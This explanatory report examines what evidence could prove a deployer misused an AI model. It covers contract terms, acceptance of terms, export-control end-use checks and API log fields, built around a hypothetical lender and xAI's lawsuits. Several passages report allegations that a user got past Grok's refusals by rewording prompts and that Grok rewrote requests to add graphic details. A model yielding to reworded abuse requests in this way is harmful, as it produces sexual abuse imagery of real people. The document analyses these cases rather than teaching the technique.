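# Records That Could Prove a Deployer Misused an AI System

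## Developers, deployers and the facts a misuse claim needs

Companies that train AI models sell access to other companies, which build the models into their own products and office routines. When one of those products harms somebody, or a customer breaks the terms of sale, the company that trained the model may say that the customer misused it. To support that claim, it needs records, mainly the contract and any signed statements about use, logs of requests to the model, data about who held the account, marks that tie an output to the model that produced it, and the customer's own files.

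### The chain from model to end user

The developer is the company that trains a model and offers it to others. The deployer is the organisation that builds the model into its own product or work, and the end user is the person who uses that product. Real chains are often longer. A cloud company may host the model, and several deployers may work in sequence or side by side. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that nobody controls the whole chain.

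A deployer usually reaches the model through an API, an interface that lets its software send requests to the developer's servers (or a cloud company's) and receive answers. Each request carries text, images or files. If the server stores these along with the answer, the result is a content log. The other details of the request are metadata, including the time, account, API key, internet address, model version and volume. Metadata can show that a certain account sent a request of a certain size at 14:02, but not what the request was about. The developer's records do not cover what happens after the answer leaves the server.

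The contract also binds the deployer to a usage policy, the developer's published list of forbidden and restricted uses. Developers may know little else about what their customers build. In November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring customers to register their applications and turned to monitoring instead, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026).

Suppose a hypothetical lender buys access to a developer's model under terms that forbid credit refusals without human review. Its software sends each loan application to the model and asks for a recommendation with reasons. At first, a loan officer reads every file marked "decline" before a letter goes out. As the backlog grows, the lender connects the model's answer directly to the program that sends the letters. One applicant is refused because the model mistook her maternity leave for unemployment, and she sues the developer.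 The developer says the lender misused the model, and it may well be right. But the decisive act, sending the letter when nobody had read the file, happened on the lender's computers after the model had answered. The requests the developer received look the same before and after the change.

The EU's AI Act uses the terms provider and deployer, which do not match developer and deployer exactly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, includes the changes that the EU made to the Act in July 2026. Under Article 3, a provider is a person or body that "develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model", or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional.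 The provider is roughly the developer, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) counts three roles in the Act, because the provider of a general-purpose model and the provider of a system built on it can be different companies. If the lender built the loan-screening system itself and runs it under its own name, it is probably both the system's provider and its deployer.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, identified the developer and deployer in each case without relying on those fields in existing incident databases, which follow other definitions. It treated as the deployer whoever used the system under its own authority in the particular use that led to the harm. Under that test, a journalist who tries out a system already on sale is a deployer, but an account that only publishes output someone else made is not. A provider that leaks what users gave it counts as the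 deployer of that processing.

### Misuse and the things people confuse with it

Misuse is use that the contract, the usage policy or the instructions do not allow. People also apply the word to several other things, and a developer that picks the wrong label will look for the wrong records.

If the model reads maternity leave as unemployment in every file, the product has a defect, whether or not a loan officer checks the result. The same case can also involve misuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, lists intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour and information security as separate categories of risk. That separation works for planning an audit, but both the model's error and the missing review contributed to the one letter the lender's applicant received.

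Misuse is still misuse if the developer could have foreseen it. The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but can result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other software, including other AI. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to evaluate the risks of such use as part of its risk management. A busy lender skipping a review step is easy to foresee, so a developer could prove the misuse and still have to explain what it did to prevent it. Under Osborne Clarke's text of Article 3, the intended purpose also depends on promotional and sales materials and statements, as well as the instructions. A salesperson who had demonstrated fully automatic refusals to the lender would therefore have weakened the developer's case.

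A deployer that alters a system may take over responsibility for it. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it makes a "substantial modification" to it, or if it turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one by giving it a new purpose. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. When the deployer becomes the provider, the original company ceases to be the provider of that specific system, though it must normally hand over documentation and help. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, so the developer's terms can have legal effect even without a suit for breach.

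Sometimes someone other than the deployer misused the system. An applicant who uploads a forged payslip is abusing the lender's product, and the lender may have kept every promise it made. An intruder who has copied the lender's API key can send thousands of requests that all appear under the lender's name. Contracts can settle who is responsible for those requests. For example, the *k12 terms*, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets for schools, make the customer "responsible for all activity under its account". Such a clause is not evidence of who sent the requests.

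### The five facts

A claim that a deployer misused a system, and that the misuse explains the harm, needs five facts:

1. The rule: a term, policy or instruction in force at the time forbade the use.
2. The conduct: the forbidden use took place.
3. The identity of the actor: the deployer did it, and not an end user, a contractor or a thief.
4. The actor's knowledge: the deployer knew the rule and knew what it was doing.
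5. Causation: the misuse brought about the harm.

Any one of them can fail while the other four stand.

Developers publish their usage policies, which makes the rule look like the easiest fact to establish, but they also revise them. OpenAI bars "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and names credit among those areas, in a version that took effect on 20 November 2026. A refusal that September falls under an earlier version. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person with authority to change a loan recommendation to "meaningfully review" it before anyone uses it to implement the decision. Under an older announcement, Anthropic's *usage policy update*, the requirements for high-risk uses applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. A lender could have argued then that a recommendation read only by its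 own software was not consumer-facing.

The wording matters as much as the date, because a clerk who clicks "confirm" on 400 refusals in an hour has arguably provided human review, but hardly meaningful review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines the stricter phrase for automated decisions in lending and several other fields from 1 January 2027. The reviewer must have training, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. A consumer in Colorado can request this review after a refusal, so far as it is commercially reasonable. The lender might also point to an exemption in Anthropic's policy for software that applies a fixed rule while the model exercises no judgment about the individual.

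The developer in the lender case has very little evidence of the lender's conduct. Its content log, if it kept one, holds the application and the word "decline". Only the lender's systems could show whether a loan officer then opened the file, unless the time on the applicant's refusal email can be used to work it out. If the email arrived four seconds after the model answered, nobody read her file first. The time is no use as evidence if the lender sends its letters in a nightly batch.

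Even when the records clearly show what was done, they may not show who did it, because an account identifies a customer and not the person using it. A contractor may have run the screening, or a sister company that never accepted the terms.

An actor's knowledge depends on what they had seen and been told. A lawsuit that xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, filed in July 2026 illustrates the kind of evidence that can show this. xAI accuses a user of generating child sexual abuse material, and The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) reports that this is apparently the first time an AI developer has sued a user over its own system's output. According to the complaint, the man opened several accounts under false identities and kept submitting altered versions of prompts that Grok had refused. These are allegations, and the defendant has not publicly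 responded. A user who rewords a request after a refusal will struggle to claim he did not know the rule. But the evidence is also awkward for xAI, which is defending cases in London and Baltimore over its own responsibility for Grok's images, because a log of a user rephrasing requests until one worked also shows that a safeguard failed.

That user was working inside xAI's own product, where xAI could record each attempt. A deployer's knowledge is harder to establish. The lender's lawyers accepted the terms, but the engineer who connected the letter program may never have read them. A manager's order to switch off the review suggests the lender knew about the change, whereas a software update that silently bypassed the loan officers' queue could have gone unnoticed.

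A claim that meets every other requirement can still fail on causation. Suppose that loan officers, when they still read the files, upheld the model's "decline" in 997 cases out of 1,000. A review would then probably not have helped this applicant, even though the lender's failure to carry one out was a breach. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that an injured person must also show the right causal chain from the defendant's act to the injury, and may never learn that a particular AI system played a part. Anthropic requires its customers to tell people that AI contributed to such a decision, but not to name the model. Colorado's act goes further and gives a refused consumer a way to ask for the system's name, version and developer.

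### Who must prove it, and to whom

In a civil case, the party that makes a claim generally has to prove it. The Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model instruction available to federal judges in the western United States, requires jurors to find the claim "more probably true than not true". The same test applies to an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove. California's equivalent, the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 200. Obligation to Prove* (2003), contrasts this with the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Any probability over 50 per cent meets the civil standard, so if the evidence balances exactly, the party with the burden loses.

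Having to prove all five facts makes the test harder than it sounds. If each were 80 per cent likely and independent, the chance of all five being true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Each would have to be roughly 87 per cent likely for the combined chance to pass one half. Jurors do not multiply like this, and the facts are seldom independent. A memo in which the lender's operations chief orders staff to stop reviewing refusals is strong evidence of the conduct, the actor and the knowledge together, so it is worth more than several records that each bear on one fact.

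Developers need to show much less to close an account. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to show knowledge or harm first. Anthropic may warn a user it suspects of a violation, or limit, suspend or terminate their access, though it says that triggering one of its automatic blocks does not by itself indicate a violation. OpenAI withholds access where it "reasonably believe[s]" this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, and customers can appeal.

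A plaintiff in a breach of contract suit must prove the rule, the conduct and the actor to the civil standard. Knowledge usually matters little, because a company can break a contract by accident, and causation matters mainly for the size of the damages.

When an injured person sues the developer, she must prove her own case, but where the law treats misuse as a defence, the developer must prove the misuse. Even proof of all five facts may not be enough. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend in the United States is for a third party's misuse to bar liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it, and courts may differ on what that means. Colorado has its own rule for discrimination suits. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, a law firm's summary, the act creates no new right to sue, so the applicant would have to rely on existing anti-discrimination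 law. In such a suit, the developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a manner the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Because any one of these is enough, a contract that forbids unreviewed refusals may not protect a developer whose advertising invited them. The section does not specify who must prove how the deployer used the system, so the applicant might have to prove it despite having the least access to the records.

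Regulators, by contrast, first ask whether each company met its own obligations. An EU authority can, on a reasoned request, require the provider of a high-risk system to hand over its documentation and any automatic logs it controls. A provider that never evaluated foreseeable misuse cannot excuse itself by blaming the deployer. Deployers of these systems must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Colorado will require deployers to keep compliance records for three years. The difference in retention periods could decide a case like the lender's, since a rejected applicant may easily take more than six months to find a lawyer and sue.

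*Acting with AI* (2026) points out a conflict of interest, since the company most likely to face liability also controls the logs. It proposes that courts respond to missing or doctored logs with sanctions, a shift in the burden of proof, or an adverse inference, the assumption that a lost record would have hurt the party that lost it. These remedies work well enough against a defendant, but in the lender's case the applicant sued only the developer, and the gaps are in the lender's files. The developer would first have to bring the lender into the suit, obtain its records by court order, or already have a contractual right to see them.

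## Contracts, signed end-use statements and export control checks

The developer and the deployer agree to the contract before anything has gone wrong, which gives it an advantage over most later evidence. It can establish what the rule was and, with the right supporting records, much of what the deployer knew, but it can't show what the deployer then did. Governments have collected signed promises about use for export control for decades, and they face the same limit even with on-site inspections.

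### Proving which text applied

The terms in force on a given day usually consist of more than one document. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporate the usage policy, a list of supported regions and a set of terms for particular services. Each has its own revision history.

Developers keep some of that history in public. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) remain online with a banner marking them as replaced. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, links to earlier versions from its *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers, last updated on 27 October. OpenAI prints a version code at the foot of each page of its services agreement, so anyone with a copy of the May 2025 edition, since replaced, can identify it.

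A company's own archive of its terms comes from an interested party, so an outside copy helps. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, captured OpenAI's business terms on 19 August 2026. It recorded the date printed on them (1 January 2026), its last successful capture (21 October) and a hash, a short code computed from the text that would change if anyone altered a character. It had found no change since its first capture. In a dispute about conduct in September, this record would be useful neutral evidence of the published text. But a court would have to trust that ConductAtlas computed the hash when it says it did, and a customer with a negotiated contract may never have been covered by the published terms.

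A new version may not take effect on the date it carries. Changes to Anthropic's commercial terms take effect 30 days after the company posts them or otherwise notifies the customer, or immediately if a change in the law prompted them, and they do not apply retroactively. The terms incorporate the usage policy, which suggests that the same period applies to it. If so, a stricter review rule posted on 1 September would bind the lender on 1 October, and a refusal letter sent on 20 September would fall under the old rule.

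SpaceXSI's business customers must follow its usage policy "as it may be updated from time to time", and that clause sets no notice period. A developer that relies on such wording takes a risk. Goldman's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* discusses *Trimble v. Entrata*, which a federal appeals court decided on 11 August 2026. Tenants who paid rent through an online portal had ticked a box accepting its terms, but the portal's owner could change those terms at will, and tenants became bound to the new version just by visiting the site. The majority held, with one judge dissenting, that the owner's promise to arbitrate disputes was illusory under Maryland law because the owner could escape it at any time.

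The case concerned consumers and an arbitration clause, so it does not decide whether a lender must obey a revised usage policy. But Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argues more broadly that a power to amend without actual notice is "a toxic provision for the entire TOS". A developer can easily avoid the problem by emailing each customer the new text and keeping a record of the message.

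### Proving that the customer accepted it

A company accepts terms through a person, so the developer needs to know who that person was and whether they had authority to bind the company. Anthropic forbids anyone to accept for an organisation without that legal authority, and OpenAI has the customer confirm it. SpaceXSI's terms treat whoever signs or clicks through as "duly authorized". None of these terms prove that the person had authority. For example, an engineer who opens an API account with a company card has given only his own word that he can bind the company.

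In practice, a business that pays invoices for a year will struggle to deny that it had a contract. The developer will find it harder to prove that the business knew about the restrictions, because payment by the accounts department is poor evidence that anyone who designed the product had read them. A signed order form that names a responsible officer is better evidence of both the contract and that knowledge.

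Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer's affiliates may work in the customer's workspace under the same organisational ID, and the customer is responsible for what they do. An affiliate that wants a separate arrangement must sign its own order form, and OpenAI then creates a separate workspace and ID for it. So if the lender's sister company ran the loan screening, the order forms would help show whether the lender was responsible for it. If the two companies shared an ID, though, it would not show whose staff had sent a request.

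An online sign-up does not always bind the user to the provider's terms. In *Skaggs v. X.ai*, a Grok user sued over the disclosure of private information, and xAI asked to move the case to Texas under its terms. PPC Land (2026) reports that Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused on 13 August 2026, because neither the sign-up page nor the chat screen had given him conspicuous enough notice of the terms to form a contract.

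Goldman describes a sign-up page that offered four ways to register, followed by a line for people who already had an account. The notice about terms was below that line, in light grey on black, with the link in white. The judge reasoned that a new user would stop reading at the line for existing users. On the chat screen, the notice was at the bottom of the page, well away from the box where people type. The judge accepted that someone who opens an account and uses it repeatedly should expect some terms, but this was not enough without reasonable notice of them.

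A separate class action in San José shows how users can dispute a company's claim that they accepted its terms when the screens are missing from the record. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that four people accuse xAI of generating sexualised images of them. Three of them use X, the social network through which Grok published such images. xAI argued that all three had twice clicked "Got it" on a notice of updated terms and had kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had not specified which plaintiff saw which. One of the three had opened his account in March 2009, under terms with no clause binding him to later revisions.

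xAI could point to three judges in the same district who had enforced the clause sending X users' lawsuits to Texas. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge nonetheless declined to pause or move the case. Goldman told KQED that courts are "inconsistent" on updated terms and that the details of the interface matter a great deal.

These users were consumers, and a lender whose general counsel signed a 30-page agreement could hardly argue that grey lettering kept it from noticing the terms. Among business customers, that argument is most plausible for those who signed up online without a salesperson. For them, a developer needs a record of the account, the time of acceptance, the version number of the terms and a screenshot of the sign-up page as it looked then. Without these, a database entry reading "terms accepted: yes" is weak evidence.

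The deployer needs the same records from its own users. SpaceXSI requires business customers to maintain "legally enforceable" terms with their end users that protect SpaceXSI as well as its own terms do. It published this version of its terms about ten weeks after a court found that its consumer sign-up page did not form a contract.

### Proving what the customer knew

A customer's acceptance of the terms shows that it had the chance to know the rule. Developers can come closer to showing that the customer actually knew it by using the customer's own description of its use, notices of changes, and warnings.

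A customer's declared use is often missing from the records. With no compulsory registration, an OpenAI customer who signs up online may never describe its product to anyone. Sales emails, support tickets and security questionnaires sometimes fill the gap. If the lender told a salesperson in March that loan officers read every refusal, the developer can show that the lender regarded the review as part of the arrangement. The developer can also ask the customer directly, and Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to "verify Customer's identity and use of the Services". A dated answer is much stronger evidence if it comes before the harm, because lawyers will have drafted any later one.

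Under Anthropic's terms, a formal notice must be in writing and takes effect only when the other side receives it. Email to the address the customer supplied is generally enough. Anthropic also offers to email people when it updates its commercial terms or usage policy. A delivery record proves that a message reached the address, but not that the engineer who changed the lender's letter program saw it. If the address belonged to someone who had left the company, the record may prove only that the lender did not keep its contact details current. That is still of some use, because OpenAI's agreement requires customers to keep their account information accurate.

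A warning about specific conduct is the strongest of these records. Contracts lead to such warnings because a developer that wants to terminate for breach has to explain why. To terminate on that ground, Anthropic must give 30 days' notice "detailing the nature of the breach", and the customer can fix the problem in that time. SpaceXSI generally gives a customer at least two business days before suspending it for a material breach, though it can skip that step for illegal activity, urgent security risks or repeated material violations.

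Suppose the developer had written to the lender in August about unreviewed refusals, and the lender's head of operations had replied that the lender was dealing with them. The lender could not then claim ignorance of the problem if an applicant challenged a refusal made in September. But the letter would also prove that the developer knew, and the applicant's lawyers would ask why it kept serving the lender for another month. In the actual case, the developer had probably noticed nothing to warn the lender about.

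### What the clauses give the developer

These contracts forbid much more than harmful content. Anthropic's customers may not use the service to build a competing product, train a rival model or resell access without approval. OpenAI's 2025 agreement prohibits customers from trading API keys and from trying to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Proving a breach of each ban takes different evidence. A developer may be able to show from its own account data that a customer traded keys, but resale under the deployer's brand may appear in the developer's records only as heavy traffic.

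In a contract claim, the developer may not need to prove whether the lender's employee or one of its users typed a request, because the contract can make the customer responsible for both. A customer of OpenAI is responsible for "all activities that occur under its Account", including those of end users who reach the model through the customer's application. OpenAI (2026) kept the same sentence in the version approved for US government buyers in April. SpaceXSI makes a business customer "fully responsible and liable for all acts and omissions of its End Users". The developer would still need to prove to anyone outside the contract who typed the request, and for that it would need the identity checks that cloud companies rely on in abuse investigations.

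Customers promise less about opening their records. The closest Anthropic's terms come to an audit right is a duty to answer reasonable requests for information. SpaceXSI's terms go further. Once either side suspects a breach, both must notify each other and cooperate in good faith, including by providing "relevant logs, records, or access as reasonably requested". The audit clause in OpenAI's 2025 agreement instead entitles customers to a copy of an independent auditor's report on OpenAI's security. Large customers can negotiate other terms, and some spyware vendors claim a right to audit what their government clients do, but a small lender on standard terms has probably promised no more than cooperation.

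SpaceXSI's wording would let the lender's developer ask for the log of the loan officers' queue and see whether anyone opened the applicant's file. But the lender may no longer have that log.

A contract can also provide for the deletion of evidence. Anthropic's terms treat a customer's inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic must destroy promptly on request unless it keeps them to comply with the law or they are in automatic backups. A lender that expected trouble could in principle request deletion, though a court that learned of this would probably disapprove. SpaceXSI also sells a service with zero data retention, which deletes content within an hour, so the company cannot produce it later even under a subpoena. The customer acknowledges in the contract that it is responsible for preserving copies.

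#### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses, here the cost of claims by third parties. Anthropic's business customers promise to defend it against claims related to their inputs or to uses that violate its usage policy, and to pay any resulting judgment. The indemnity in OpenAI's 2025 agreement covers claims related to use that violates the agreement, to customer content and, more broadly, to "Customer Applications".

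That last category could reduce what OpenAI has to prove. If the refused applicant sued OpenAI over the lender's loan-screening software, OpenAI could seek to recover from the lender because the claim concerned the lender's application, and it might not have to prove that anybody skipped a review. Anthropic could make a similar argument because the applicant's file was an input, but if it relied on the usage policy, it would have to show a violation. A well-drafted indemnity can therefore reduce the five facts a company must prove to one or two, at least in a dispute between the companies.

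It also changes the sum at stake. Suppose the lender paid $60,000 in fees over the previous year and a court awards the applicant $400,000 against the developer. Anthropic's terms limit ordinary damages to the past 12 months' fees, so an ordinary breach claim would be worth at most $60,000. The limit does not apply to indemnities, so the lender would owe the full $400,000 under an indemnity.

The developer may not like the indemnity procedure. Anthropic must notify the customer promptly, and loses the protection if a late notice materially harms the defence. The company giving the indemnity then controls the defence, including the choice of lawyers and strategy. In the lender's case, the lender would run the developer's defence, and its lawyers would have little reason to argue that the lender caused the harm. Anthropic can reject a settlement that requires it to admit wrongdoing, but it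 has no general right under the terms to run its own defence at the lender's expense.

Neither side's indemnity applies to the extent that the claim arises from the protected company's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. If a developer's sales staff had encouraged automatic refusals, the lender would examine closely whether one of these exceptions applied. An indemnity also binds only the companies that agreed to it, so the applicant can still collect from the developer, and the developer bears the loss if the lender is insolvent.

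Outsiders will seldom learn how well these clauses work, because Anthropic and OpenAI both send disputes with business customers to arbitration, where the evidence and the decision generally stay private.

### xAI's suit against a Grok user

xAI's lawsuit, filed on 14 July 2026, is a rare public attempt to use such terms. The defendant is an end user, not a deployer, as he had no business customers and built nothing on xAI's API. The case is an unusually easy test of the contract evidence because no other company stood between xAI and the conduct.

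xAI sued a Grok user, alleging that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children and tried to turn them into sexually explicit images (Brittain, 2026, *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*). Police in South Carolina arrested the man in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The company wants unspecified damages and a permanent order barring him from Grok.

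Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes the terms xAI relies on, which prohibit "undressing or nudifying real persons", showing people's likenesses in a pornographic manner, violating privacy or the right of publicity, and sexualising or exploiting children. The wording of these rules is clear, and no reasonable person would think xAI allowed the conduct they cover.

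xAI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) took effect on 10 April, about two months after the arrest, so an earlier version must govern the conduct that led to the arrest. The April terms treat use of the service as acceptance. A month after xAI sued, a California judge in *Skaggs* rejected that kind of acceptance for another Grok user. A Texas court need not follow that ruling, and the defendant may have seen a different screen, but an image of the screen he saw would still help xAI.

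xAI also relies on an indemnity. Its consumer terms require users to cover claims and costs related to their use of the service, their content or their violation of the terms. The complaint argues that the man's conduct triggered the promise. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, found no sign that any of his victims had sued xAI, which makes it unclear what there is to reimburse yet. A reader's comment beneath the article raises another possibility. If the defendant never answers, xAI could win by default, and nobody would have argued over whether a consumer indemnity of this kind is enforceable.

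xAI's case that the defendant knew he was misusing Grok rests on the reworded prompts. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* reports that xAI also calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". Allegations in other lawsuits against xAI conflict with that description.

A class action announced in March by the plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026), alleges that xAI configured Grok to assume "good intent" when users mentioned "teenage" or "girl". It also alleges that Elon Musk promoted Grok's ability to undress people and that xAI advertised a "Spicy Mode" to paying subscribers. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* covers a separate complaint, which alleges that xAI, unlike its competitors, failed to filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data. If the plaintiffs prove these claims, they will have shown that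 xAI invited some of the conduct it prohibited in writing.

The two sides also describe xAI's records very differently. xAI's complaint cites 52,222 suspended accounts and 73,604 reports in 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, and says the reports led to at least 244 arrests. Lieff Cabraser reports its clients' allegation that the Center found 90 per cent of xAI's reports to be of no use to police, because xAI left out the user information needed to find the offender. Techdirt quotes a further allegation from a woman whose stepfather had used Grok to make thousands of such images of her. She alleges that xAI sent in only the original photograph and did not respond when police asked for the generated images and his internet address. Many of the reports may concern the same people, or people abroad, so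 the small number of arrests per report proves little by itself. But a developer that wants a court to trust its logs against a user will have to explain why it did not give similar logs to the police.

Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports the company's defence in London against Jess Asato, a Labour member of parliament, over sexualised images of her. SpaceXSI argues, as developers usually do about deployers, that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Asato replies that the company admits its system rewrote users' requests and added graphic details. A log of only the users' words would support SpaceXSI, while one that also included the rewritten requests might support Asato. The same question arises whenever a developer adds instructions to what a deployer sends.

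### How export control uses signed statements

Anthropic's terms bar customers from exporting the service or providing access to it where US law prohibits the destination, the recipient or the use. OpenAI's current terms make the customer solely responsible for complying with sanctions and export controls. Enforcing the export control law behind both clauses has long required determining whether a buyer used a product as promised, which is much like the question a developer faces.

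In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations. The State Department licenses arms. Both agencies obtain promises before a sale and check some sales.

The process usually starts with an end-user statement. On the Commerce Department's standard form, the buyer and the final recipient describe their business, the goods and the intended use, and an official from each signs. They also promise to send another statement if the facts or their intentions change. For many larger licensed sales to China, the exporter needs a statement from China's Ministry of Commerce. For significant military equipment, the State Department requires a certificate in which the recipient promises not to pass the equipment on.

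Before granting an export licence, the government can check the buyer's end-use statement. An officer finds out, often by visiting, whether the buyer exists, operates at the address given and has a plausible need for the item. A company that ordered high-end laboratory pumps but rents a room above a travel agency would fail this pre-licence check. AI developers seldom check statements from customers who sign up online before relying on them.

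After delivery, the government may carry out a post-shipment verification, in which an officer visits the site and looks for the item. The officer may also compare serial numbers with the shipping papers and ask staff how they use the item. If it is gone, the recipient has to account for it. The officer can therefore check the signed end-use statement against physical evidence that the buyer does not entirely control.

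Exporters and other parties must keep transaction records for five years, counted from the latest of several events, including the export and any re-export or diversion they know about. Five years is ten times the EU's minimum for deployers' logs, and long enough for an investigator to examine a sale after something goes wrong.

If the Bureau cannot verify a foreign party for reasons outside the US government's control, it can add that party to the Unverified List without proving misuse. For example, an office may have vanished, a recipient may be unable to show where the goods went, or a foreign government may refuse to arrange the visit. Exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions for that party. Before shipping it goods that need no licence, they must obtain a statement in which the party promises to obey the rules and cooperate with checks, signed by someone with authority to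 bind the company.

In October 2022 the Bureau adopted a policy that set deadlines for foreign governments to allow checks. If a government prevents a check on a party for 60 days, the Bureau starts the process of adding that party to the Unverified List. After another 60 days it can begin moving the party to the Entity List, which imposes a licence requirement that is often close to a ban. In December 2022 the Bureau removed about two dozen Chinese parties from the Unverified List after checks took place, and moved nine Russian ones to the Entity List. The removals were some evidence that the deadlines worked on a government with a reason to cooperate.

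#### Numbers and weak points

The Bureau completed more than 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, a record at the time, compared with tens of thousands of licence applications in a typical year. Blue Lantern, the State Department's smaller programme for arms exports, usually closes a few hundred cases a year. Roughly a fifth or more tend to end unfavourably, meaning that officials could not confirm the transaction or found something wrong with it. Staff choose many cases because of warning signs, so that rate does not apply to arms exports in general, but it does show that checks often fail to confirm signed paperwork.

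Checks abroad depend on the host government. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and its officials attend, which gives a recipient time to prepare. The Bureau has also had only about a dozen export control officers posted overseas, each covering a country or region, and it supplements them with agents sent from the United States on temporary trips.

Resale is harder to catch because the person who signed the statement may have intended to break it from the start. In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with deceiving suppliers about who would end up with their computer servers, which may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. If the charges are right, the false statements helped the sale go through and later became the evidence against the people who made them.

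#### AI chips and remote access

Chips of this kind linked export control to the problem of AI misuse. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide and for the parameters of some of the most capable models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, that it would rescind the rule.

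On the same day, the Bureau issued guidance about warning signs in chip sales and about data centres. A company renting out computing power could need a licence if it knew that a customer would use advanced chips to train models for a weapons programme or military intelligence service in China or certain other countries. Proof of that knowledge matters because renting remote access to a chip has not normally counted as an export.

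That gap weakens inspections, because an officer can visit a data centre in Malaysia, find every chip in its rack with the right serial number, and learn nothing about the customer in another country who rented them overnight. The Bureau's rule of January 2026, which allowed case-by-case licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, tried to deal with this by requiring buyers to have safeguards against unauthorised remote use. The same month, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access to controlled items within export law. Both measures shift the focus from where the chips are to who is using them.

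### What a signed statement would add for a developer

A developer could easily copy the first step. Before giving the lender access, it could ask the lender's head of operations to sign a statement that a trained loan officer with authority to change the decision reads every proposed refusal before the letter goes out. It could also require a new statement each year and whenever the process changed. The lender could not later argue that it had misunderstood the rule or that nobody senior knew of it. If the same person signed again after the automatic letters had begun, the developer would have strong evidence of dishonesty or serious carelessness.

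The second signature would still not show that the letters went out unread. A signed statement shows that the signer made a promise, and usually that they understood it. They may have signed honestly and broken the promise later, or never intended to keep it.

Export control deals with that weakness by inspecting the object. When a customer uses a model through an API, there is no object on its premises to inspect, and each use is over in seconds. Even if the customer runs a copy on its own machines, finding the copy would show only that the customer has it. The closest equivalent to a post-shipment verification is a check of the deployer's workflow and of logs that the deployer controls, and ordinary terms give the developer only a limited right to ask for those. The state can also impose penalties that a developer can't. Lying in an export statement can be a crime, and a buyer who refuses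 a visit may lose access to American suppliers generally, whereas a customer cut off by one AI developer can open an account with another the same day.

The rule for checks that officials cannot complete carries over better to AI. Officials can restrict a party they have been unable to verify, without waiting for proof that it misused anything. Similarly, if the lender ignored a request to explain how it reviews refusals, a developer could limit it to uses that need no review until it answered. Anthropic's existing duty to cooperate, together with its power to suspend customers who breach its policies, arguably already allows something close to this. The lender's silence would not prove that it misused the model, but the developer would have a dated request, a missed deadline and a reason to act before the next applicant received a refusal letter.

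## API logs and automated flags

The developer can search its own servers, though not the lender's office. Every loan application the lender screens passes through those servers, and the developer can record a good deal about each one.

### One request, field by field

At 14:02 on 20 September, the lender's software sends the model the file of the applicant who will later sue. The request names a model version and carries an API key, which the developer's servers match to the lender's organisation ID. It also contains the system prompt, which holds the deployer's standing instructions to the model, followed by the application. In the system prompt, the lender instructs the model to assess each file against the lending criteria and answer "approve" or "decline" with reasons. A few seconds later, the model returns "decline" and a sentence about a period of unemployment. The developer's safety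 software may score both the request and the response for signs of forbidden use.

Some requests also contain a tool call and an end-user identifier. A tool call is the model's instruction to the deployer's software to do something, such as fetch a credit score. An end-user identifier is a code the deployer attaches to show which of its users a request came from.

| Field | Which of the five facts it supports | What it could show about the lender |
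|---|---|---|
| API key and organisation ID | Actor | The request came through the lender's account |
| Time | Rule, causation | Which version of the usage policy applied, and how soon the refusal followed |
| IP address | Actor | Whether the request came from the lender's usual servers |
| Model version | Causation | Which model misread the leave, so that someone can rerun the file |
| System prompt | Conduct, knowledge | What the lender told the model to do |
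| Input | Conduct, causation | The lender used the model for credit decisions, and the file mentioned maternity leave |
| Output | Causation | The mistaken "decline" and the reasons for it |
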